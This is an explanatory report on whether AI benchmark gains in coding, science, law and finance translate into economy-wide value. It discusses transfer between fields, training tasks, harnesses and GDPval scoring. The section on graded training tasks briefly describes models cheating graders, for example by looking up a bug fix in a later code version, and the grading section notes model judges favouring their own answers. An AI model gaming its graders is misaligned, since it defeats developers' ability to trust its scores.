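# Do AI's gains in coding, science, law and finance show that it creates value across the whole economy?

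## What the claim says and the steps it depends on

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material on request. It reached a wide public in late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. In the four years since, the systems behind such products have improved at programming, scientific problem-solving, legal drafting and financial analysis at about the same time. Developers build these systems in much the same way, and one system usually serves all four fields.

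Some people take AI's gains in coding, science, law and finance as evidence that it is creating value across the whole economy. The evidence is mostly test scores, and most of the disagreement is about whether better scores lead to higher output, incomes and profits.

### The technical terms

The core of such a system is a model, a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text and other data, and in doing so learns grammar, facts and programming languages. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may come from a person's preference or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. The whole sequence of methods is called the training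 recipe.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or code. Given a software bug, a chatbot offers advice, while an agent opens the files, changes them, runs the program and tries again if it fails. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The same model can do noticeably better or worse in a different harness, so a score measures the model and harness together.

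### The words for value

The economic terms need the same care because they are easy to confuse. Suppose a firm reviews 500 contracts a month. Its lawyers cost $100 an hour and spend two hours on each contract. Customers pay $250 per review and would pay up to $300. Then the firm buys an AI tool for $10 a contract, and each review takes one hour.

| Per month | Before AI | With AI, same price | With AI, price cut to $150 |
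|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Contracts per hour | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Firm's revenue | $125,000 | $125,000 | $75,000 |
| Wages and AI fees | $100,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| Firm's profit | $25,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 |
| Consumer surplus | $25,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| AI seller's revenue | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it doubles here whatever the firm charges. Revenue is what the firm takes in, and profit is what remains after costs. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. At either price, AI makes the firm and its customers together $45,000 a month better off. But if competitors buy the same tool and force the price down to $150, the firm's revenue drops by 40 per cent and its profit is lower than before, so anyone reading only its accounts would conclude that the tool had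 failed.

The table also leaves out what the lawyers do with their 500 spare hours a month. If they find other work that pays as well, the economy gains roughly what the firm saved, but if they sit idle, the $45,000 has come out of their pay.

Labour productivity can also rise because a firm buys more equipment for each worker. Economists therefore also calculate total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain.

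### The claim in its advocates' words

The companies that sell the models make the claim most forcefully. In its *Announcements* for 9 November 2026, Anthropic presents two new Claude models that "set a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". In the prospectus it had filed two weeks earlier to sell shares to the public, the company warned that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop "the most advanced and capable AI models" (quoted in Dotson, 2026, *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO*). So Anthropic bases its business on general capability rather than on a particular program for lawyers or banks. Broad benefit is also part of its legal purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people the company affects and the long-term benefit of humanity.

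The strongest version of the argument starts by contrasting AI with ordinary software, which improves one trade at a time. A better accounting package doesn't help a chemist, but a developer who improves a training recipe pays for the improvement once and gets a model that is better at accounting, chemistry, contracts and code. These jobs share tasks, such as reading, drafting, calculating and checking, that are part of the work in almost every industry. The value should therefore appear across the economy and not in one product line.

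Investors hear a version of this claim that includes a market size. Anthropic and its peers argue that their models can increasingly do knowledge work, including legal drafting and code review, from start to finish, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026). Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC told the magazine that one could argue the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

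Anthropic's reported estimate of its total addressable market, meaning the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, is more than $30 trillion. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, takes the figure from a Wall Street Journal story of August 2026, in which people familiar with the matter described what Anthropic was likely to tell investors. The story appeared two months before the filing, so the figure is a press report of a plan and should not be quoted as part of the prospectus. For comparison, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year. Uber's equivalent estimate in 2019, which Wall Street thought aggressive, was $6 trillion.

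The estimate is so large because it counts the human labour that models could do, not what customers spend on software. Even if models could do all that work, their sellers would not collect the wages. In the invented firm above, AI replaced $50,000 of lawyers' time and brought its seller $5,000, but a market estimate based on labour would count that customer as $50,000. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Doubled to approximate a full year, that is about a tenth of one per cent of $30 trillion. The $30 trillion is best read as a ceiling on the work in question, not as a measure of the value AI has created so far.

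In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, lists several benefits that have already arrived. Claude designed new protein binders, small proteins that latch onto a target. This step in drug design usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, which used to take up to a day. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These cases come from very different fields, as the claim predicts. But Anthropic, which sells Claude, chose the cases, and a list of successes doesn't show what share of the work in each field has changed.

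The company's income looks narrower than its list of cases. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits its revenue growth to Claude Code, an agent for programmers, and Claude Cowork, its counterpart for office work. This is one observer's reading of the accounts, and office work covers many industries. Still, growth from two products fits poorly with the idea that the value does not depend on a product line.

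### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads widely, keeps improving and sets off further innovation in the industries that use it. (They shorten "general-purpose technology" to GPT, which is unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT.) If generative AI is one of these technologies, history supports the claim that it creates value across the economy, but also suggests that the gains will take a long time to appear.

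Electricity is the usual example. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the large productivity gains in American factories came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation in 1990. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the rest, including the shafts and belts that carried power from the engine to each machine. The large gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the floor around the flow of work. That often required a new building, and owners were slow to abandon old ones that still worked.

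Baily, Byrne and colleagues assess generative AI against the three criteria in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a review article published in spring 2026. They are economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve.

The economists find that AI has high potential to spread across the economy but is used unevenly. The US Census Bureau's survey had 17 per cent of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 per cent the previous November. They attribute most of the gap to who answered, because the Census sample represents American firms in general, while large corporations dominate McKinsey's. They also reproduce Anthropic's 2025 analysis of millions of Claude conversations, in which programmers and scientists accounted for far more of the use than their share of jobs. Occupations with 87.6 per cent of all employment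 had a share of use at most barely above their share of jobs. Use in these conversations was far from evenly spread across the economy, but they came from one company's customers and predate the past year's agents.

Further innovation is the easiest criterion to satisfy. ChatGPT was an example, since it gave a chat interface to models that people had previously reached through programming tools or a developers' website. Baily and colleagues add office and coding assistants, kits for connecting AI to robots, and agents that book medical appointments and submit insurance claims. These examples show that companies are building products on the models, but they are weaker evidence on whether those products pay for themselves. Baily and colleagues also note that some companies' efforts to use generative AI have disappointed so far.

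Their discussion of continuing improvement is the most relevant to the claim. They point out that labour productivity rises only when people can accomplish more with input costs held fixed. A laboratory can raise a benchmark score by spending more on computing and data, which was the main method for several years, so they look for falling costs. Research they cite found that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. A $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 chip performed 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the cost per unit of computing fell by a factor of nearly sixty. Falling costs are better evidence of economic improvement than a rising score, since they would let users do the same work for less.

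Baily and colleagues also discuss inventions in the method of invention, which make research itself more productive, as the microscope did. An ordinary invention raises productivity while it spreads and then stops adding to growth, whereas one that speeds up research can keep raising the growth rate because it makes other inventions arrive sooner. Baily and colleagues see possible uses for AI in observation (repairing imperfect images), analysis, the organisation of research, and communication, but they leave open whether it saves time on scientific writing once someone has reviewed and edited the drafts.

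The supporting numbers are weaker here because they measure effort and talk rather than discoveries per dollar, which is what the category is about. Patents related to AI have run about 50 per cent above their earlier level since 2019, and since 2023 about 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned AI near words about research on calls with investors.

The economists' verdict varies a little in strength within the article. In the abstract they find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI belongs in both categories, and in the conclusion they find "strong evidence" that it has the potential to. The two statements are compatible, since it is easier to show that something could transform an economy than that it is doing so. They expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity, with a wide range of plausible sizes and dates, and they give five reasons for caution:

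- Firms may not reorganise themselves around AI, and earlier AI spread mostly where little reorganisation was necessary.
- The complementary investment takes time. The transistor and the basics of computer design existed by the end of the 1940s, and the productivity surge from information technology came some fifty years later.
- Companies are building data centres and power plants on a forecast of demand, and wrong forecasts of this kind have done substantial damage in the past.
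- Researchers disagree about whether models grasp the structure behind phenomena or only apply a bag of rules of thumb, which would limit their use in science. The papers cited on either side date from 2022 to early 2025, before most of the models now in use, so this doubt probably deserves the least weight of the five.
- Earlier machine learning and other information technology already contribute to growth, and that contribution may be fading. Generative AI would first have to replace it before anyone saw growth speed up.

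### The eight links

There are eight links between better scores in coding, science, law and finance and value across the economy, and the rest of the report covers them in this order. Unlike the others, the last two, national figures and profits, are where a gain should show up. Either can stay flat for years even when the gain is real, as the long wait for electricity's effects suggests.

1. The gains are broad. Models have to be improving at many kinds of work, including kinds that no company chose to advertise. This breaks if developers publish the fields where scores rose and keep quiet about the rest, or if tests in different fields mostly measure the same narrow skill.

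2. The gains share a cause. If a better recipe lifts everything, then fields that nobody trained for should improve as well. Suppose instead that developers buy each gain separately, with one large set of practice tasks for coding and another for finance. Then every new field costs new money, and progress in law is no reason to expect progress in, say, logistics.

3. The tests resemble paid work. A test usually supplies a clear brief, the necessary files and a scoring rule. Clients often supply none of these. The link fails if the parts of a job that the tests leave out are the parts that take the time or carry the responsibility.

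4. People at work do better with AI. To know this, researchers have to compare them with similar people who work without it. Time spent checking and correcting the AI's output can cancel the time saved, and a gain among beginners may not carry over to experts.

5. Faster tasks raise total output. If drafting takes up a quarter of a job and AI makes drafting instantaneous, the rest of the job still takes three quarters of the old time, so output per hour rises by a third at most. What remains contains the bottleneck tasks, those that AI does not speed up and that limit how much the whole job or firm can gain. The link also breaks when nobody puts the freed hours to use.

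6. Firms use it widely. A company that has bought licences has not necessarily changed how it works. If heavy use stays within software firms and a few large corporations, the effect may be big there and still small for the economy.

7. National figures move. Labour productivity and total factor productivity should grow faster than they would have without AI. The trouble is that nobody observes the economy without AI, and a boom in data-centre construction or an ordinary upswing can raise growth too. In the other direction, the statistics largely miss consumer surplus, so flat figures would count against the claim without refuting it.

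8. Someone profits. It could be the AI companies, their suppliers or the firms that buy the tools. If competition passes the whole gain on to final customers, as in the last column of the table above, the economic claim survives and the investors' version of it does not. If the tools cost more to supply than customers will pay for them, and customers cannot point to savings either, then both are in trouble.

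## Testing whether gains in many fields have one cause

Scores in coding, science, law and finance could be rising together for two reasons. One is transfer, in which training gives a model general abilities, such as planning, searching files and checking its own work, that help even in fields nobody targeted. The other is spending, in which laboratories buy expert data and build practice tasks for one field after another, and scores rise only in the fields they cover.

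The gains already made are real whether they have one cause or several, so the question matters mainly for fields that developers have not yet paid to improve.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the same choice in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* as one between a "deep" world and a "contingent" world. In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each separately because customers want all of them. The truth could lie anywhere between these extremes. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

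### How a model learns from graded tasks

Most of the field-by-field spending goes to reinforcement learning tasks. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and at the companies that sell them these tasks.

A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is usually a program or another model that scores the result. The environment is whatever the model can act on, such as a code repository or a copy of Excel. In one example, the environment is a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, which financial traders use for market data. The model has to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies, and the grader compares its answers with the correct figures.

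Suppose the model attempts that task 64 times and succeeds three times. Training makes attempts like those three more likely. If all 64 fail, or all succeed, no attempt is better than the others, so the model learns nothing. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model passes at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and they may drop a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent.

There is good reason to expect gains from training on one kind of task to transfer to others. Successful attempts tend to be those in which the model read the right file, noticed an error and checked the result before finishing. The model uses the same parameters for all its work, so strengthening those habits on spreadsheets could also help with contracts.

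There is an equally good reason to expect training in one field not to help in others. The grader rewards a model for any method that passes, including cheating or learning where one simulated program keeps its menus, and neither is useful elsewhere. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about cheating, for instance a model that looks up the fix for a software bug in a later version of the same code. One founder told them that maths tasks are easy to create but transfer less well than other tasks.

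AI laboratories can afford to buy training tasks in many fields. Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and the company Mechanize estimates that laboratories spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training. At those rates, a thousand tasks in a new field would cost at most $4.4 million, including computing. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year, enough to buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each. Interviewees expected much of the growth in training tasks to be in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

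The chip maker NVIDIA gives an unusually frank account of targeted training in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Its researchers built a finance environment to train the abilities that the Vals AI Finance Agent benchmark measures. They compared their practice tasks with the benchmark's list of categories and generated more where they found gaps. This is a sensible way to make a better financial assistant, but if a model trained this way then scores higher on that benchmark, the rise is not evidence of transfer from other fields.

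### Extracting a general factor

People who believe these gains have a single cause often point to the general factor, one underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across different tests. The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single quantity explained the pattern.

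1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more because its scores are more spread out.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call it the first principal component. Divide its variance by the number of tests to get its share of the total.

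If four fields all correlate with one another at 0.7, the first component weights them equally. Its variance is 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1, which is one field's own variance of 1 plus its correlations with the other three. The total variance is 4, so the first component explains 3.1 / 4 = 77.5 per cent of it. If the fields were uncorrelated, it would explain 25 per cent.

That sounds like strong evidence for one ability, but the release date alone could produce it. Suppose each field also correlates 0.85 with the date on which the developer released the model. The correlation that remains between two fields after removing the date is

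(0.7 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = −0.0225 / 0.2775 ≈ −0.08.

The general factor has vanished, since the largest component now explains only 27 per cent of the variance. But this result depends on how strongly each field correlates with the date. If that correlation were 0.7, the remaining correlation between fields would be 0.41 and the largest component would still explain 56 per cent.

The correlation of 0.7 is realistic. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. It warns that correlations will be higher when the tested models have a wide range of release dates, since models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

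In Epoch AI's component analysis, the first component captures about half the variance and has positive weights on every benchmark listed. The second is much smaller and only borderline significant, with positive weights on agent tasks and negative weights on vision and hard maths. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude. It takes this component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product.

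Newer analyses find a larger first component on smaller sets of tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer analysed 19 models that all had scores on the same five tests, which included general knowledge, maths, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each test, it still explained 77 per cent, and the correlations between tests averaged 0.71. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

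*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most careful version of this test, with hypotheses fixed before Zhu looked at the data, a leaderboard from July 2026. The main results use 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component explains 79.4 per cent of the variance in these scores. On a related measure, which counts only the variance that the benchmarks share, the leading factor's share is 74.5 per cent, and it falls to 59.6 per cent after adjusting for release date. Because the sample is small, the true fall could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 percentage points.

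Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or customer service. They did not form a separate factor under the rule set in advance, and the average of the other tests predicted 77 per cent of the variation in scores on a held-out test. So a model that does well on academic questions usually does well on job-like tests too. Three factors together predicted 81 per cent, so a single score loses some information.

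Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened when models that reason at length arrived in late 2024. On four tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 64 per cent. But the later period includes only four models, and Zhu's larger and newer sample still has one dominant factor, so this decline should carry little weight.

None of this shows why the scores rise together. Scores in every field would rise with time whether better recipes improved all of them or developers spent more on each field every year. Subtracting the effect of the date therefore removes real progress in either case, and a remainder near zero, as in the worked example, would not refute transfer. A large remainder wouldn't prove transfer either. Among models released in the same month, those from a laboratory with a bigger budget could lead in every field because the laboratory can buy more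 practice tasks in each. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical factor, which summarises correlations, from a causal one, which explains them, and the calculation supplies only the statistical kind.

### Training on one kind of work and testing on another

A better check is to look for gains in fields that had no targeted training. This is hard for the leading commercial models because outsiders don't know what the companies trained them on. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual, but outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a given model. Researchers who train open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, at least know what training they added.

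The clearest experiment is in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained an open-weight Qwen model on 363 long office-type tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsers and the command line. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model improved from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, and from 44.9 to 47.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work.

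The model's habits also changed. On 731 matched software tasks, the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5 to 73.3 per cent, and the average number of lines it added fell from about 416 to 112. This looks like the kind of transfer that would help in many fields, because the model checked more and rewrote less.

There are reasons to be careful with the result. Mehta and colleagues ran the full experiment once, so they cannot say how much another run would differ. The training began with examples from another model, Kimi K2.6, so some of the gain may come from imitating that model rather than from practice on office tasks. The office tasks included command-line work, which software engineers do routinely. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data and has an interest in showing that such data has wide effects.

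If we take the result at face value, we can roughly measure how much of the gain carried over by dividing the gain on the new kind of work by the gain on fresh tasks of the kind the model practised. The table adds an experiment from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), in which researchers trained a model on automatically generated problems and tested it on increasingly different ones.

| Experiment | Gain on the practised kind | Tested on | Gain there | Share carried over |
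|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | 17.5 points | Fixing software | 5.8 points | 33% |
| Mehta and colleagues | 17.5 points | Command-line work | 2.8 points | 16% |
| *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* | 0.56 | New problems of a similar type | 0.63 | 113% |
| *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* | 0.56 | Two groups of more distant problems | 0.24 and 0.16 | 43% and 29% |

Points on different tests are not equivalent, so the percentages are only a guide. Still, both experiments suggest partial transfer, and in the second, transfer shrinks as the new work becomes less like the old.

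Training in one field can improve a model's work in others when the task stays the same. In *AgentJet* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 1,000 finance questions that required it to search for evidence and write a report. Its score on a general test of research reports rose from 0.127 to 0.476, and was nearly the same on finance topics (0.479) as on other topics (0.475). This suggests that a model trained to research companies can research other subjects in the same way, but it doesn't show that the model can do a different kind of task, such as drafting a contract.

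*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes something similar within programming. After reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks, a model improved by 4.7 to 20.0 points on six outside coding benchmarks, including under two harnesses not used in training. The model therefore had not only memorised the quirks of its training environment, but these results don't show whether the gains extend to law or science.

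Other results are less encouraging. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning changed scores in unfamiliar tool-using domains by only about one point. A modified method that targeted recurring kinds of mistake did two to four times as well, so transfer depends on how developers train a model as well as what they train it on. Results are also mixed on whether maths training helps with coding. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), maths training helped with puzzles but made coding worse, whereas in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), training in either maths or coding improved the other. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice at games raised a small model's algebra score by 21.8 per cent.

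*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) may have the most relevant finding for law. It compared fields where a program can check the answer, such as maths and code, with open-ended ones where it can't. The model improved at maths and code almost regardless of what it practised on. It improved on open-ended requests only when trained with a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people would like them, and it improved more when the practice was more open-ended. The study did not cover agents, but if the same holds for them, progress in coding will not by itself bring much progress in legal advice.

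The experiments suggest that the gains come partly from general improvement and partly from training on each field. Some general skills, especially working habits, carry over between fields, but a laboratory that wants a large gain in one field still does best to train on that field.

### Swapping the harness and keeping the model

A third possibility is that the gains come from the harness (the model's tools, memory and instructions) rather than from training. A better harness can raise scores in several fields at once. To check this, researchers can run the same model in several harnesses on the same tasks and compare the differences in scores with those between models.

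*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) did this for 19 models and five harnesses between November 7 and December 2, 2026, with 84,600 attempts in total. Its 100 tasks are everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant that fits everyone's budget and schedule, and each comes with a folder of messy and sometimes contradictory files.

| Typical gap between best and worst | Changing the model | Changing the harness |
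|---|---|---|
| All 18 models tested in all five harnesses | 47.9 points | 8.3 points |
| The five highest-scoring models | 7.9 points | 9.6 points |

Across the whole field, the choice of model matters far more than the choice of harness. This is partly because the comparison covers 18 models but only five harnesses, and the gap between best and worst is usually wider in a larger group. But a difference of nearly 40 points is too large for that to be the main reason, and harnesses probably don't explain the gains from weak models to strong ones.

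Among the leading models, the choice of harness can affect scores more than the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3 per cent of attempts in a harness called Pi and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, a gap of almost 10 points. Its average over all harnesses was 62.5 per cent, against 61.9 for Claude Fable 5.2. So when a developer announces that its new model beats a rival by five points in finance, the lead may come from the harness if the two models ran in different ones.

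Koc and colleagues are cautious about the comparison among the top five models because they picked those models by their scores in the same experiment. Changing the harness changes the prompt, tools and runtime together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference. The study also has conflicts of interest. Some of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which graded 90 of the 100 tasks, was also one of the models tested. It agreed with human graders 89.9 per cent of the time on a sample of single criteria.

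### Apodex 1.1, a published recipe

*Apodex 1.1* (2026) is useful for trying out these checks because it describes both training and results across several fields, which few developers do.

They began with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate good examples, on reasoning, coding, maths, science, finance, search and professional documents. They trained separate variants on general, agentic and coding data and merged them into one model. They then used reinforcement learning on long tasks. They generate office-type tasks from a register of 33 domains, 318 occupations and 1,208 groups of work products. After each round, they sort the model's failures, including its benchmark errors, by the ability it lacked, and build the next tasks to teach those abilities.

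The scores rose in every field in the table. The "simple loop" is a minimal harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In Agent Team, a lead agent delegates parts of the job to other agents.

| Test | Kind of work | Apodex 1.0 | 1.1, simple loop | 1.1, Agent Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 16.5 | 34.4 | 38.5 |
| FrontierFinance | Investment research | 40.3 | 48.7 | 54.3 |
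| FrontierScience-Research | Physics, chemistry and biology | 28.3 | 55.0 | 63.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 49.0 | 53.2 | 56.1 |

The recipe's gains in all four kinds of work don't show that improvement transfers between fields, because the training mixture covered all four. The developers also decided what to build next partly by looking at benchmark errors, which directly supports the spending explanation. To separate transfer from spending, they would have to repeat the recipe without, for example, the finance tasks and measure how much of the 8.4-point gain in the simple loop remained.

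The last two columns use the same model, so comparing them gives a rough check on the effect of the harness. Moving from the simple loop to Agent Team accounts for between a fifth and two fifths of the total gain over Apodex 1.0, depending on the test. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the harness, because the team also uses more computing and the developers trained the model to delegate. Still, someone who compared only the first and last columns would credit the model with gains that partly come from the way it was run.

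Apodex 1.1 also covers many fields but is not equally good at all of them. It scored 70.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the lowest of the five models listed, while its Agent Team had the best score in the FrontierFinance comparison.

### Does buying skills one at a time count against generality?

Sceptics think the purchases themselves are evidence that models don't generalise as people do. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that people don't rehearse every piece of software before they start a job. If models generalised the same way, he argues, laboratories would not need an industry to build practice versions of web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the progress on benchmarks to "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions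 and answers aimed at exactly the abilities the benchmarks test.

I think developers' purchases of training tasks are weaker evidence against transfer than they look. In the experiment by Mehta and colleagues, office training raised office scores by 17.5 points and software scores by 5.8. A developer who saw those results would believe in transfer and still buy software tasks. But the purchases show that developers expect direct training to be worth the money, which counts against the strongest form of the transfer explanation.

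The usual reply is that even if a model could learn a skill on the job, teaching it once in training is cheaper than teaching it separately for each customer. The thousand tasks discussed earlier cost $4.4 million, which is $440 per firm if 10,000 firms use the resulting skill. That is less than a company would spend training its staff to use a spreadsheet, and additional customers add nothing to the training cost. At the same prices, a laboratory could cover all 318 occupations in Apodex's register for about $1.4 billion, well below the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026. On this view, it hardly matters to the economy whether the breadth came from transfer or from training on each field separately.

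The reply depends on continued funding. If every gain costs money, as Epoch AI notes, progress stays broad only as long as growth and investment let developers pay for it in every field at once.

Patel accepts the reply for common tools such as browsers and command lines, but objects that most jobs depend on skills particular to one company or place. Patel's example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner answered that a model could easily learn to do that. Patel responds that the model would have to learn it for the way this particular laboratory prepares its slides, then do the same for each of the many other small tasks in the job. The economics differ from those of common tools, because only one laboratory would pay for a skill that no other laboratory needs.

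## Reading scores on set professional tasks

A percentage score means something different on each test of professional work. A score of 85 per cent on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, means that graders rated the AI's work at least as highly as a professional's on 85 per cent of tasks. A score of 38 per cent on GDP.xlsx, a test of spreadsheet work, means that 38 per cent of attempts met every item on a checklist of about eleven. One model could earn both scores with work of similar quality.

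### How researchers build and grade a test

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published in September 2025, is the best-known test of professional work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which people do at least 60 per cent of their tasks on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations range from lawyers and software developers to film editors and concierges, and people in them earn a combined $3 trillion or so a year.

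Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product a professional made in response. In one task, a technician for a touring band must draw a one-page stage plan that shows every microphone, loudspeaker and amplifier. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

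Grading is harder than writing the tasks. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) list programs, people and AI models as possible graders in *Work Agents*, a survey of the field. A program can't tell whether a memo would satisfy a client, so people or AI models grade documents, either by comparing the AI's version with a professional's or by marking it against a rubric (a list of requirements).

In GDPval, an expert in the same occupation sees the AI's product and a human professional's without labels, and either picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour, so OpenAI had experts grade only a subset of 220 tasks, which it has made public. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the AI's product wins or ties.

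Two experts who graded the same pair agreed 71 per cent of the time. OpenAI also trained an AI grader, which agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval to estimate economic value per unit of energy, a Gemini grader agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. AI graders therefore agree with experts nearly as often as experts agree with each other, though Patwardhan and colleagues warn that models often favour their own answers. The comparison is also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself in its answers.

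The result also depends on which professional supplied the comparison. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) tested 55 people and AI agents on the same company-valuation tasks under the same conditions. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. An AI that matches "a professional" could therefore score anywhere in a wide range. GDPval compares AI with experienced professionals, which makes it a demanding test, but each task has only one human answer.

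### GDPval's scores since 2025

| Reported in | Best model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

This is a rise of 37 points in seven months. The April figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which also gives 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI wrote the test and was reporting on its own model, although in the first round it ranked a competitor's model highest. The recruitment company Mercor runs a *GDPval* leaderboard on the 220 public tasks, where the highest score is 79.9 per cent.

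An AI with a win-or-tie rate of 50 per cent is still behind professionals, because ties count in its favour. It equals them when it wins as often as it loses. Graders called a tie in 14 per cent of comparisons for GPT-5.2 Pro. At that rate, two equally good workers would each win 43 per cent of comparisons, and the win-or-tie rate would be 57 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent and lost 26, so it was ahead of the professionals by this measure, but by less than comparing its win-or-tie rate of 74 per cent with 50 suggests.

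Work that loses to a human expert's can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5's losing entries to a new group of experts, whose most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but the human's was stronger. In 23 per cent of cases they thought the AI's version was better. They rated about 29 per cent of the entries bad or catastrophic, including about 3 per cent that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

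### Elo ratings rank models only against each other

OpenAI's later announcements don't include a win-or-tie rate. The professional-work table in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) has GDPval-AA ratings instead, and the tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, have neither measure.

GDPval-AA uses the same tasks but drops the human professional. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the models in one harness and has AI judges choose between pairs of their products. It turns the results into Elo ratings, the system chess uses. On the usual Elo scale, if one model's rating is *d* points above another's, judges should prefer it in this share of comparisons:

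1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

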